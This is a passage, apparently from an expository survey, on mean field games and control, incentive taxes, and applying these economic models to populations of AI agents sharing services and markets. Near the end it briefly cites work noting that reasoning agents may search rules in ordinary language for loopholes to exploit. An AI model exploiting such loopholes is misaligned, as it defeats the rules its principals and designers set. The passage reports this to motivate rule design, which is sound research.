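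Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues call this gain, 0.0222 here, the price of instability. It is a difference rather than a ratio like the price of anarchy, so its size depends on the units of cost. It is zero only when the optimum is an equilibrium. Under mild conditions, that requires the derivative term to be zero for every state and at all times, which is rare. They also prove a lower bound on the price of instability that increases with the square of the effects an agent's action has on others over the remaining time.

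The price of instability can be low even when the price of anarchy is high. According to Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, the gain from defecting alone can in principle be close to zero while the equilibrium is arbitrarily worse than the optimum. Each agent would then have almost no reason to break the rule, but if they all broke it, the population could drift to a far worse state.

### When a share of the population defects

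Let a share $p$ of agents defect, and let the rest keep following the rule that was optimal when everyone complied. The defectors know $p$ and choose what is best for themselves against the resulting mixture. With the same numbers as before, the backlog model gives:

| Share defecting | Average leftover | Cost to a defector | Cost to a complier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single agent) | 0.160 | 1.0662 | 1.0884 |
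| 20% | 0.186 | 1.0781 | 1.0969 |
| 40% | 0.207 | 1.0885 | 1.1046 |
| 70% | 0.235 | 1.1019 | 1.1150 |
| 100% | 0.257 | 1.1132 | 1.1240 |

The last entry in the right-hand column is the cost to a single agent that goes on complying when everybody else has defected.

Defectors do better than compliers in every row. Both face the same population and cost function, but a defector uses the best possible reply to that population and a complier uses some other rule, so a complier can never do better than a defector, whatever $p$ is. Once some agents defect, the compliers' rule is also no longer the best one for the group, because the planner designed it for full compliance.

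Defectors are better off than under full compliance as long as their cost is below 1.0884, which in this example means that fewer than about 39.8 percent defect. Beyond that share, defectors are also worse off than if everyone had complied, but each would do even worse by going back to the rule. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists whenever agents dislike crowding. They state without qualification in their introduction that defectors have a lower cost than in the original social optimum, but this is true only below the threshold.

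Agents may not know how many others have defected. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues therefore also study short-sighted defectors, who respond in each round to the population they saw in the previous one, while more compliers join them. If 10 percent of the remaining compliers defect in each round, 41 percent of agents have defected after five rounds, and the population eventually reaches the ordinary equilibrium. If the share defecting in each round falls towards zero quickly enough, some agents never defect, and the population settles between that equilibrium and the social optimum.

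These adjustments converge if each response is smaller than the change that prompted it. They converge in the backlog example, where a defector cuts its own leftover by 0.43 units when the average leftover rises by one unit.

### Learning either solution by trial and error

The methods so far assume that we know the dynamics and the costs. An agent can also learn from experience, and Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, propose one algorithm for both problems. It extends Q-learning, which keeps a table $Q(x,a)$ of the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $x$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The extended version also keeps an estimate $\mu$ of the population's distribution and updates both at every step:

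$$\mu_{k+1} = \mu_k + \rho^\mu_k\big(\mu_k P^{Q_k,\mu_k} - \mu_k\big),$$

$$Q_{k+1}(x,a) = Q_k(x,a) + \rho^Q_k\Big(f(x,a,\mu_k) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a'}Q_k(x',a')\big] - Q_k(x,a)\Big).$$

The term $\mu_kP^{Q_k,\mu_k}$ is the population distribution one step later if everyone chose the lowest-cost action in the table. The function $f$ is now the full cost of one step, $x'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The learning rates $\rho^\mu_k$ and $\rho^Q_k$ set how quickly the two estimates change.

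If the distribution changes much more slowly than the table, the agent can find its best reply to an almost fixed population. The population then gradually shifts until it matches that reply, which gives the equilibrium. If the distribution changes much faster than the table, it adjusts to each revision of the rule before the next one, as though everybody had already adopted the rule. A planner evaluates a rule in the same way, so the algorithm moves toward the social optimum.

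However, the ratio of the learning rates can't do this with the two updates as written. When both estimates stop changing, the table gives a best reply to $\mu$, and $\mu$ is the population that this reply produces. This is an equilibrium by definition, however fast either estimate changed. To find the optimum, the entry for each pair $(x,a)$ has to use the population that would result if everybody in state $x$ took action $a$.

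Angiuli and colleagues do define the planner's table in this way. *Convergence of Multi-Scale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (2023) explains that this requires a separate distribution for every pair of state and action. With 100 states and 10 actions, the program must store 1,000 distributions instead of one. The paper also gives precise conditions for convergence and smooths the choice of action so that a tiny change in the table can't suddenly redirect the whole population.

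Later work covers a wider range of problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics* (2021) extends the algorithm to problems with a fixed end date and to agents who affect one another through their actions, such as traders selling the same asset. *Analysis of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Control Games* (2024) covers the class of problems that includes the interpolated games. *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?* (2024) analyzes convergence for both problems in a single framework, and *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (2025) does so for continuous states and actions. Actor-critic methods don't need a table because they train one function to choose actions and another to evaluate them.

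The algorithm needs the experience of only one agent, because it estimates where the population is from the states this agent visits. For the planner's problem, this works only if the environment computes costs from that estimate. In a real population, the other agents would not change their behaviour just because one agent tried something new. An agent learning there would see how its own costs respond when the population does not change, which is the information it needs to find the equilibrium, not the optimum.

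### What the large-population limit assumes

All these results treat the population as infinitely large and its distribution as predictable. That is a good approximation only under three conditions.

The approach requires that no single agent be large enough to move the population by itself. In the saving example, even 50 similar agents were enough to make the error small. A dominant company or a single widely used platform would have to be modeled separately.

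Agents must also be interchangeable. They can differ in wealth, workload or permanent type, as long as the state records the difference and agents in the same state face the same costs and odds. But they may affect one another only through the distribution. A supply chain doesn't fit, because it matters to each firm which supplier fails.

Finally, agents' luck must be independent, so that it averages out. In the backlog example, one agent's leftover work has a standard deviation of 0.66. With 10,000 independent agents, the standard deviation of the average is only 0.0066, small enough to treat the average as a fixed number. If the luck of any two agents has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is 0.21, which is more than the entire average backlog at the optimum, and adding more agents hardly reduces it. The luck of copies of one language model might be correlated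 if they tend to make the same mistakes. A model can include shocks that hit everyone, but solving it then requires the heavier methods used for economies with booms and recessions.

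## Turning a planner's solution into rules that self-interested agents follow

In the backlog example, each agent gained by breaking the planner's rule as long as the others kept it. So a planner who has computed the best rule still has to get agents to follow it. The planner can command every choice and punish disobedience, or can change what agents gain from each choice so that each agent does best by choosing what is best for the group. The altered costs in mean field games and a tax on saving in the Aiyagari economy are both examples of the second approach.

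### A savings tax that each household gets back

Dávila and colleagues show that either approach can reach the constrained optimum. In the two-period economy with identical households, suppose the government takes a share $\tau$ of the return on savings. The household's Euler equation becomes

$$u'(\omega-K) = \beta R\,(1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}[u'(c)],$$

while the planner's condition has no tax but adds $\Delta$ to the right side. The two agree if

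$$\tau = -\frac{\Delta}{\beta R\,\mathbb{E}[u'(c)]}.$$

The tax rate therefore equals the planner's extra term, $\Delta$, divided by the private benefit of saving, with the sign reversed. In the worked example, $\Delta$ at the optimum is −0.1 and the private benefit is 1.6, so the rate is 1/16, or 6.25 percent of the return. With this tax, households choose to save one third instead of 0.348.

The tax raises 0.036 per household, which the government returns to each household as a lump sum. The tax still discourages saving, because a household that saves less pays less tax but gets the same rebate. If the rebate changed with the household's own payments, the tax would have no effect. When households differ in wealth, each one needs a fixed rebate equal to the tax it pays under the planner's solution, because equal rebates would move income from large savers to small ones, which the constrained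 planner may not do.

### Why the rate differs between households

In the version of the example without wage risk, half the households start with 2/3 and half with 4/3. The planner wants more saving, so the tax becomes a subsidy, and each household pays for its own subsidy through a lump-sum tax. The optimal subsidy is about 5.2 percent of the return for the poor and 8.7 percent for the rich. The rich get the higher rate because $\Delta$ is the same for everyone, so it is larger relative to their lower marginal utility.

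The differences are much larger in the high-dispersion economy. Dávila and colleagues find that the subsidy adds more than 14 percentage points to the return of the luckiest households, while some of the least lucky earn little more than the market interest rate, which is negative. The top rate is so high because these households are impatient. They discount the future at 12.7 percent a year, so a rich household whose consumption has levelled off will hold its capital only if it earns about that much. The market return at the planner's optimum is −2.9 percent, so the subsidy has to make up nearly all of the 15.7-point difference.

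With more than two periods, the rate has to depend on a household's history. Its current earnings and wealth, together with the distribution of both across the population, contain everything relevant about that history. But if households knew that saving more this year would raise their subsidy next year, they would save extra to get it. Dávila and colleagues therefore write the rate as a function of past earnings shocks, which a household can't influence.

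To set these rates, the planner must know every household's earnings history, people's utility function and the odds of future earnings. The planner also needs the whole distribution to compute $\Delta$. Dictating each household's saving directly would require the same information, so the tax makes compliance easier but doesn't reduce the information needed.

### Making do with a few simple taxes

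No real government sets a separate tax rate for every earnings history. Economists therefore also study the Ramsey problem, named after Frank Ramsey's 1927 work on taxation, in which the planner has only a few instruments and people respond to them as they like. In *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026), the planner sets a single interest rate and has to accept whatever else happens in the economy. In *Bailouts and Redistribution* (2025), the planner has three proportional taxes. In both papers, the conditions for private optimality, such as the Euler equation, constrain the planner, who can choose only among outcomes that people would bring about themselves under some setting of the instruments.

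The welfare loss from having few policy instruments can be small. In the example with rich and poor households, suppose the government must give everyone the same subsidy rate, and each household still pays back what it receives. The best single rate is just under 7 percent, and it achieves about nine tenths of the welfare gain from the two separate rates.

*Financial constraints, risk sharing, and optimal monetary policy* (Zaretski, 2025) finds a larger loss in a model with workers, bankers and entrepreneurs. When prices are flexible and the planner's weights favour workers, the unregulated economy reaches 86.2 percent of first-best welfare, measured in consumption. A full set of taxes on deposits, loans, labour and capital raises this to 98.9 percent. A labour tax and limits on borrowing alone raise it to 94.1 percent, a little over three fifths of that gain.

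### Promises that are tempting to break

Taxes on saving work through expectations. If the government will tax next year's return at the rate $\tau_{t+1}$, the Euler equation is

$$u'(c_t) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(1+r_{t+1})(1-\tau_{t+1})\,u'(c_{t+1})\big].$$

The left side depends on what people consume this year, but everything on the right except $\beta$ belongs to next year. The planner influences saving this year by promising a tax rate for next year. By then people have already saved, and a different rate may look better to the planner. Economists call such a plan time inconsistent. A planner who commands saving directly doesn't have this problem, because households' expectations don't affect how much they save.

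The gain that tempts a government to tax existing savings can be far larger than the gain from good policy. Suppose the government in the example with rich and poor households can tax capital in period 2 and share the proceeds equally. Once everyone has saved, a 100 percent tax would equalise consumption and raise average utility by about 0.033, roughly 40 times the gain from the planner's saving rule. But if households expected the tax, none would have a reason to save, and without capital the economy would produce nothing in period 2. Individual rebates remove the temptation because the government must return each household's tax to that household. The temptation remains if the government can spend or redistribute the revenue.

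One remedy is to bind future governments. Barro and Chari (2024), in *Taxation of Capital*, find that the optimal plan is time consistent if each policymaker must honour sufficiently strict commitments about people's initial wealth, measured in utility. Where nobody can enforce such commitments, the economy may have to hold less capital. In the model of *Taxing Capital to Protect It* (2026), the ruler can seize what the owners of capital are due, so larger payments to capital make seizure more attractive. This limits how much capital a credible plan can support. If the ordinary Ramsey plan calls for more, the best credible plan holds capital at the limit.

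### Banks under planners with and without commitment

*Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts* (Zaretski, 2025) compares the two kinds of planner in an economy where banks lend depositors' money to firms. Bankers could run off with 21.6 percent of their bank's assets, so depositors lend to a bank only while staying in business is worth more to the banker than running off. This limits how much the bank can borrow. The value of staying in business depends on future asset prices, and therefore on future policy. In the unregulated economy, the borrowing limit binds about 40 percent of the time, and when it starts to bind, banks cut lending and a recession can follow. Under either planner, it binds roughly a tenth as often.

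More bank lending in one quarter raises the price of capital in that quarter. If banks and depositors expect that higher price one quarter ahead, staying in business becomes worth more to bankers, and depositors trust them with more money. A planner who can commit to future policy counts this earlier benefit, but one who decides afresh each quarter ignores it because the earlier quarter is over. A later planner would therefore not carry out the plan that was best at the start. Zaretski models the lack of commitment as a game between successive planners, who can influence later planners only through the capital and debt they leave behind.

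The planner with commitment also promises future transfers from newly founded banks to those that survive. Zaretski calls these preemptive bailouts, because they make it more valuable to stay in business and so help prevent a crisis. They average about 0.5 percent of bank assets. The plan is time inconsistent, but not because of these promises. Moving money between banks after the fact has no effect on household welfare, so a later planner would be indifferent between keeping and breaking them.

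The government can implement either planner's solution with these transfers and a tax on deposits or on loans, which sometimes has to be a subsidy. A minimum capital requirement generally can't replace the tax, because it can restrict banks but can't subsidize them. With commitment, the welfare gain over the unregulated economy averages about 0.75 percent of consumption. This gain includes the correction of price effects that both planners make, so it doesn't measure the value of commitment alone. The baseline calculation of the plan with commitment leaves out precautionary saving.

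### When agents know more than the planner

The separate subsidies for rich and poor households work only if the government can see what each household started with. If the government sees only how much people save, a rich household does better by claiming to be poor. It would then collect about 0.044 in subsidies and pay back only 0.015, whereas an honest rich household pays back all of the 0.078 it receives. To prevent this, the planner has to choose a rule under which nobody gains by lying.

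Biais, Gersbach and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Efficiency With Private Information*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, solve such a problem for a large population. Each person runs a business with capital $k$, which earns an expected return of $\mu$ a year with risk $\sigma$. Only the owner sees how well the business did, and can hide some of the output and consume it. The planner may move goods and capital between people. But with full insurance, everyone would report bad luck, so owners have to be better off when they report success. If $b$ measures how strongly an owner's expected lifetime utility responds to the business's luck, honesty requires

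$$b \ge \rho\,k\,u'(c),$$

where $\rho$ is the discount rate. The right side is the benefit of consuming a little hidden output. It is greater for owners who manage more capital, and smaller for those who already consume a lot. So this model, unlike the Aiyagari economy, explains why insurance is incomplete.

With logarithmic utility, the planner's solution ties everyone's consumption to their capital by the same proportion. In market terms, each person keeps the same share $y$ of their wealth in their own business, where

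$$\frac{\sigma^2 y^3}{\rho} + y = 1.$$

A single market can produce this outcome. The government offers a safe bond at a fixed interest rate $r$ and sells as many bonds as people want. People then put a share $(\mu-r)/\sigma^2$ of their wealth into their business and the rest into bonds. If the government sets $r = \mu - \sigma^2 y$, they choose the planner's share, $y$. Nobody has to report anything, because owning part of the business exposes people to their own luck by exactly the amount that would have been needed to make them report honestly.

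For example, let the discount rate be 4 percent, the expected return 12 percent and the risk 40 percent. Then $y$ is one half, the right interest rate is 4 percent, and the economy grows by 4 percent a year. If the government offered 2 percent instead, people would put 62.5 percent of their wealth into their businesses. Growth would rise to 5.6 percent, but people would consume less at first and bear more risk. If everyone starts with the same capital, the lower rate is as bad as permanently losing about 10 percent of consumption. Money can replace the bond if the central bank picks the right growth rate for the money supply, which is zero with these numbers.

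One interest rate is enough here because everyone should hold the same share of their wealth in their business, however rich they are. That follows from strong assumptions: everyone has the same technology, returns are proportional to capital, and attitudes to risk don't change with wealth. In the Aiyagari economy, the right distortion to saving differs from household to household, so a single price can't produce it. The government must also keep to its announced rate. *On the Optimality of Differential Asset Taxation* (Phelan, 2025) studies entrepreneurs who can misreport profits and run off with capital. Implementing an efficient allocation there requires separate linear taxes on profits, investment and interest, along with collateral limits and transfers to newborns.

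### Learning which payments work

In all of these schemes, the planner knows what agents want, even if some of their circumstances are hidden. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) drops this assumption. Its model has only one agent and one principal, who offers the payments. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions affect its own reward, the principal's reward and the next state. Before each choice, the principal can offer to pay the agent for taking a particular action. Social welfare is the sum of both rewards, in which payments cancel.

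The scheme has two phases. In the first, the principal looks for the smallest payment that would make the agent choose action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\tau^*_s(a) = \max_{a'}\,Q(s,a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $Q$ is the same kind of table as in Q-learning, but with the agent's rewards instead of costs. Suppose the agent's favourite action is worth 0.9 to it and the principal wants one worth 0.6. The principal doesn't know that the difference is 0.3, but can offer 0.5 and see that the agent accepts, then offer 0.25 and see that it refuses, and keep halving the interval. Ten offers narrow a range of one down to about a thousandth. Because the agent is still learning and makes mistakes, the principal repeats each offer over a long batch of episodes and looks at how often the agent accepts.

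In the second phase, the principal uses these payments to steer the agent, and learns by trial and error which actions are worth paying for. The smallest sufficient payment leaves the agent exactly as well off as if nobody had intervened. The principal therefore gets almost all of any gain in welfare. This makes the scheme efficient, because the principal does best by choosing the actions with the highest joint reward.

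Helou's guarantee concerns regret, the total welfare lost over $T$ episodes compared with the best policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order

$$T^{\alpha} + T^{\gamma} + T^{\kappa}.$$

The three terms come from the search for payments, the principal's learning, and the agent's mistakes. All three exponents are below one, so the average loss per episode goes to zero, though perhaps slowly. If the largest exponent is 0.75, cutting the average loss to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many episodes.

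The theorem assumes that every state comes up often enough in each batch and that the agent's own regret grows no faster than $T^{\kappa}$, with $\kappa < \alpha$. The batches must also be long enough for the precision of the payment estimates. But Helou measures the agent's regret against the policy that would be best without any payments. An agent that ignored every offer and followed that policy would have no regret, and the principal could never steer it. The proof needs the stronger condition that, within each batch, the agent does nearly as well as it could given the payments on offer. This would also rule out an agent that turns down good offers in the hope of better ones.

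The simulation doesn't test the two-phase scheme. An agent can either reach its goal quickly while polluting or take a costly detour that reduces pollution. A fixed subsidy for the detour raises welfare and lowers pollution, but Helou chose the subsidy in advance to offset the agent's cost, so the principal had nothing to learn.

*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) is a forerunner of this idea. It studies two players who can pay each other and who learn their own preferences as they play. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people affected by an externality can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and transaction costs are low. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) studies a principal who sets incentives for several agents without knowing their costs. The principal commits to a rule that bases payments on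 the agents' observed actions, and improves the rule as their responses reveal more about their costs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, extend this kind of learning to many agents whose situations change over time. Their planner sets the incentives that would be right if its current estimates of the agents' preferences were correct, and adds small random changes to see how the agents react. The random changes fade as the estimates improve. Zhang and colleagues prove that the population's path converges to the social optimum, and that regret and the planner's cumulative budget imbalance grow more slowly than time. Their proof assumes linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which reduce each agent's unknown preferences to a limited set of coefficients. It also assumes that agents respond to every new set of incentives by playing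 the resulting equilibrium.

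## Describing a population of AI agents in the same terms

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works through a task over many steps and can call tools, send messages or spend money. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and providers charge by the token. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, handled 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026. Requests to the same provider compete for the same processors, so each agent affects how quickly the others can work. A population of AI agents can therefore have the same structure as the economy of savers.

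### The parts of the model

| Part | Economy of savers | Population of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| State | Wealth and earnings | Task, remaining budget, permissions, knowledge of the principal |
| Action | How much to save | A request, a bid or a tool call |
| Shared quantity | Capital, and through it the wage and the interest rate | Queue length, a market price, what is left of a common resource |
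| Luck | Random changes in earnings | Hard or easy tasks, bursts of work, tools that fail |
| Policy | Saving rule | Deployment rule |
| Welfare | Sum of households' utilities | Sum of agents' payoffs, if these measure what the work is worth to the principals |
| Planner's constraint | Missing insurance and separate budgets | Whatever the deployer cannot change |
| Planner's extra term | Value to everyone of the price changes from one more unit saved | Effect of one more request or bid on all the other agents |

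A deployment rule specifies what an agent does or may do, given its situation and the state of the population. The planner in the Aiyagari economy dictates what each household saves. A platform that hosts other people's agents usually can't dictate what they do, but it can limit how often they send requests or charge them for sending requests.

The state has to include everything that makes one agent's prospects different from another's, and for AI agents that includes the model they run on. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of the company's employees. The stronger of two models sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the weaker one, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was only $12, so a description of this market by budgets and wishes alone would miss much of what determined the results.

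### What the deployer cannot change

The constrained planner had to accept that nobody sells insurance. For AI agents, the limits that must be accepted depend on who sets the rule. He and colleagues describe a shared model service that minimises the total cost of computing, delay, switching between providers and complying with regulations. It must meet fixed quality and safety requirements for each task, finish urgent tasks by their deadlines, and keep each provider's work within its fixed capacity. A provider can't add a data centre immediately but might by next year, whereas a company that only rents the service can't add one at all.

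Missing information can also be a constraint. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents interviewed people for about five minutes each, then traded books on their behalf. When an agent ranked ten books, it agreed with its principal on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short partly because of how agents traded, but mostly because they knew too little about their principals, which better trading rules alone could not have fixed.

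Some limits are deliberate. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes a hypothetical summer afternoon in an office building. An agent for the electricity grid offers to pay the building to use 120 kW less between two and four o'clock. The building operator's agent proposes to save 150 kW by letting the rooms warm up, because the payment rises with the reduction. The tenants' agent may agree to 27 degrees instead of the usual maximum of 26. To protect people who have no say in the negotiation, no deal between agents may take an occupied room above 28.

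A separate program checks the plan before any command reaches the cooling system. It predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floor, with a margin of error of 1.2 degrees, so the temperature could exceed the 28-degree limit and the program rejects the plan. The operator's agent then proposes to cool the building in advance and save only 120 kW. The new prediction is 26.7 degrees, or 27.9 with the margin, and the program accepts. The exchange takes 47 seconds. A planner choosing the best energy rule would treat the 28-degree limit as fixed, even though people could amend it by a slower procedure. Four agents in one building are too few for the large-population methods, but those methods might suit thousands of such buildings on one grid.

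### A toll on a shared service

Suppose that many identical agents use one service. Each picks a request rate $x$, and its payoff is

$$x - \tfrac12 x^2 - xX,$$

where $X$ is the average rate. The first two terms are the value of the requests, which falls from one request to the next because the agent sends the most useful ones first. The last term is the cost of delay, which grows with the agent's own requests and with everybody else's.

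An agent that takes $X$ as given chooses its request rate $x$ so that $1 - x - X = 0$. The agents are identical, so $x = X$, the equilibrium rate is 1/2, and each agent's payoff is 0.125. A planner who sets one rate for all agents maximises $x - \tfrac32 x^2$, because $X$ will equal $x$. The best rate is 1/3, with a payoff of 0.167. The planner's extra term here is $-X$, because each extra request further delays all the requests that other agents send.

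A toll of 1/3 per request makes self-interested agents choose the planner's rate, since $1 - x - X - \tfrac13 = 0$ also gives $x = X = 1/3$. Each agent then pays 1/9 in tolls. If the operator returns the money in equal shares, each agent ends up with 0.167. If it keeps the money, each agent is left with only 0.056, less than half of what it had without the toll. The total, including the operator's revenue, is higher than without the toll in both cases, but an operator that keeps the money takes more than the whole increase.

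Without the toll, each agent has an incentive to leave the optimum. If it expects the others to stay at 1/3, its best choice is 2/3, which raises its payoff by 1/18, from 1/6 to 2/9.

*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) gets the same numbers from a model in which each traveller either uses a road or stays at home. The value of the trip is spread evenly across travellers between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, half of them travel and total welfare is 0.125. Welfare would be highest, at 0.167, if only a third travelled. The two examples agree because in both, the next most valuable use of the service is worth $1 - X$. We can therefore interpret the toll either as making every agent send fewer requests or as keeping out the least valuable jobs.

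### Agents with different needs

Now suppose the first request is worth 0.8 to half of the agents and 1.2 to the other half, with everything else as before. In equilibrium the two groups send 0.3 and 0.7 requests, and at the optimum they send 0.133 and 0.533. The same toll of 1/3 gets both groups to the optimum, because a request delays everyone equally whoever sends it and all payoffs are in the same unit. In the Aiyagari economy, the best savings subsidy was different for rich and poor households because the same benefit was worth more in money to some households than to others.

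A cap works less well than the toll when agents differ. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests allocation caps and priority queues for platforms where the agents of well-resourced users take most of a scarce resource. If agents are identical, a cap of 1/3 has the same effect as the toll. With the two groups above, the best single cap is still 1/3, but it achieves only about half of the possible gain because it holds both groups to the same rate even though one group's work is more valuable.

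The operator doesn't need to know what requests are worth to the agents. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) studies a toll equal to the harm at the current state of the population instead of the harm at the optimum. In the request example, that harm is the average rate. If the operator sets each day's toll to the previous day's average rate, and agents settle into the new equilibrium each time, the rate goes from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, and approaches 1/3. This works only if the operator can observe the population. In other games, such a toll can leave the population at an equilibrium that isn't the best one, much like the planner's problem with two solutions.

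Real prices for model use partly account for the harm from congestion. He and colleagues explain that a flat price per token can't reflect this harm, because two requests of the same length can cause very different delays depending on when they arrive. They interpret discounts for patient customers as a rough substitute. OpenAI, for instance, charges half price for work that can wait up to 24 hours.

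Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, lets site owners admit AI companies' crawlers for free, block them, or charge a flat price per request. Bots made up 57.4 percent of the traffic to web pages on that network by early June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*. The charge is meant to pay publishers for their content, so nothing ties it to the burden that a request places on others. In the request example, an operator that wanted to maximize revenue would charge 1/2 instead of 1/3. Agents would then send too few requests, at a rate of 1/4, but the total payoff, including the revenue, would be 0.156, which is still higher than with no toll.

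### Harm through delays and harm through prices

The externality in the request example is technological, because one agent's requests directly slow another agent's work. The example involves no luck, but even if it did, insuring every agent would leave the externality in place and the equilibrium rate at 1/2. The saving externality, by contrast, is pecuniary and disappears if identical households can insure their wages. Ghoroghi's buildings also have a technological externality. Each approved command uses up some of the margin that keeps rooms cool or the power connection within its limit, so if the program approves requests in the order they arrive, agents have a reason to submit theirs before the others do.

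The same scarcity can instead affect agents through prices. Suppose the service never slows down, but can handle only 1/3 of a request per agent and sells this capacity at the price that balances supply and demand, which is 2/3. If some agents demand more, the others pay more, but the provider gains exactly what they lose and the capacity still goes to the most valuable requests, so adding a toll would not help. *Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information* (2025) uses such a price in a model of bots that bid for computing capacity. The price rises while the bots request more capacity than is available, and in equilibrium it is above zero only if they use all of it.

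So before concluding that agents bid too much because they drove up a price, a regulator should check whether money is worth more to the people who lose from the price change than to those who gain, as it was in the Aiyagari economy.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which two personal assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, and the other compensates it in a currency that only agents use. The assistant that gave way can spend this later, when its user needs something more urgently. If urgent needs arrive at random and nobody insures against them, agents would have a reason to hold a buffer of the currency, just as households hold savings. Prices would then affect agents with small and large balances differently, and the equilibrium could be constrained inefficient even though no agent slows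 another down. Tomašev and colleagues don't analyse this problem, but anyone who designs such a currency would probably have to.

### One operator or many principals

If one operator runs every agent, it can implement the planner's solution directly. Lee and colleagues give the example of a coding system in which one agent plans, another writes the code and a third reviews it. These agents have different jobs but no objectives of their own, so they count as one decision-maker. In the request example, the operator would set every copy's rate to 1/3 without a toll.

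The operator can still get the wrong answer by testing changes on one copy at a time. Suppose all copies run at a rate of 1/3 and the operator tries 2/3 on one copy. That copy's payoff rises from 0.167 to 0.222, so the test looks like a success. If the operator then gives every copy the new rate, every copy's payoff falls to zero. To find the optimum, the operator has to test each change on the whole population, or on a separate population large enough to have its own queue.

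When agents serve many principals, no one can install a rule in all of them, so we have to ask what each agent will do for its own principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents that search, negotiate and buy for people to dramatically reduce the cost of doing business in digital markets. Such markets already exist on a small scale. In Project Deal, 69 employees each had one agent with $100 to spend, and the agents made 186 deals without asking anyone for approval. In June 2026, the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* that the cryptocurrency exchange was opening a marketplace where agents hire and pay one another.

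The large-population model doesn't fit haggling over a used bicycle very well, because each price depends on two particular agents. It fits standard goods such as computing time better. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) identifies allocation as the layer still missing from the protocols for commerce between agents. Allocation means choosing who gets a scarce resource, and it is the part of the problem that the planner's solution addresses.

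Agents also seem to handle the first case better than the second. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), they cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

### A few large platforms

Many populations will be a mixture. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks the likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. The request example shows what that could mean for a shared service. A platform that controls half of the agents counts the delay they cause one another but ignores the delay they cause everyone else:

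| Who controls the agents | Average rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Two platforms with half each | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| One platform with half, the rest independent | 0.455 | 0.140 |
| All independent | 0.500 | 0.125 |

Two platforms bring the outcome most of the way to the optimum without regulation. With only one platform, its agents limit their sending rate to 0.364, while the independent agents send at 0.545. Both groups do better than if all agents were independent, but the independent agents gain more, with a payoff of 0.149 against 0.132. Joining the platform is therefore unattractive to an agent that can benefit from the platform agents' lower rate without joining.

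The right toll also depends on who controls the agent. A platform with half the agents already takes half the harm into account, so it should pay only 1/6 per request, while an independent agent should pay 1/3. If a regulator charged two such platforms the full 1/3, they would cut their rates to 0.267, below the optimum. But platforms of this size can also move market prices to their own advantage, and a lower toll does not prevent that.

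### The case for designing AI systems as economic mechanisms

Several researchers argue that developers should build populations of AI agents around rules and payments from the start. Helou's reason is that machine learning usually treats data as given and economics usually assumes that people already know their environment, but neither assumption holds when learning systems deal with one another. An insurer that uses AI to predict risks also changes those risks, because premiums and deductibles affect how customers behave. More accurate predictions don't solve that problem, so Helou wants incentives to be part of the system's design.

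Tomašev and colleagues add that agents make decisions too quickly for people to supervise each one, so the rules have to be in place beforehand. Without such rules, they expect a large agent economy to emerge by accident, closely connected to the human one, and they warn that a crash in it could spread. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also treats the institutions around AI agents as something people can still choose.

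Ghoroghi argues that economic theory's impossibility results are as valuable as the rules it helps to design. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, no mechanism can in general guarantee efficient trade, voluntary participation and a balanced budget together. A designer who knows this can choose which of the three to give up. With a subsidy for insulating rented homes, for example, the designer gives up the balanced budget so that landlord and tenant can agree on work that benefits both.

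The main difficulty is that the theory requires numerical objectives. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, point out that many constraints on open-ended tasks exist only as instructions in ordinary language, and that agents that can reason may search the rules for loopholes. They propose having language models draft the rules, look for ways to exploit them, and revise them, but have not yet tested this part of their design. A shared service is an easier place to start because request rates and delays are already numbers.

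## Experiments that search for good rules over AI agents

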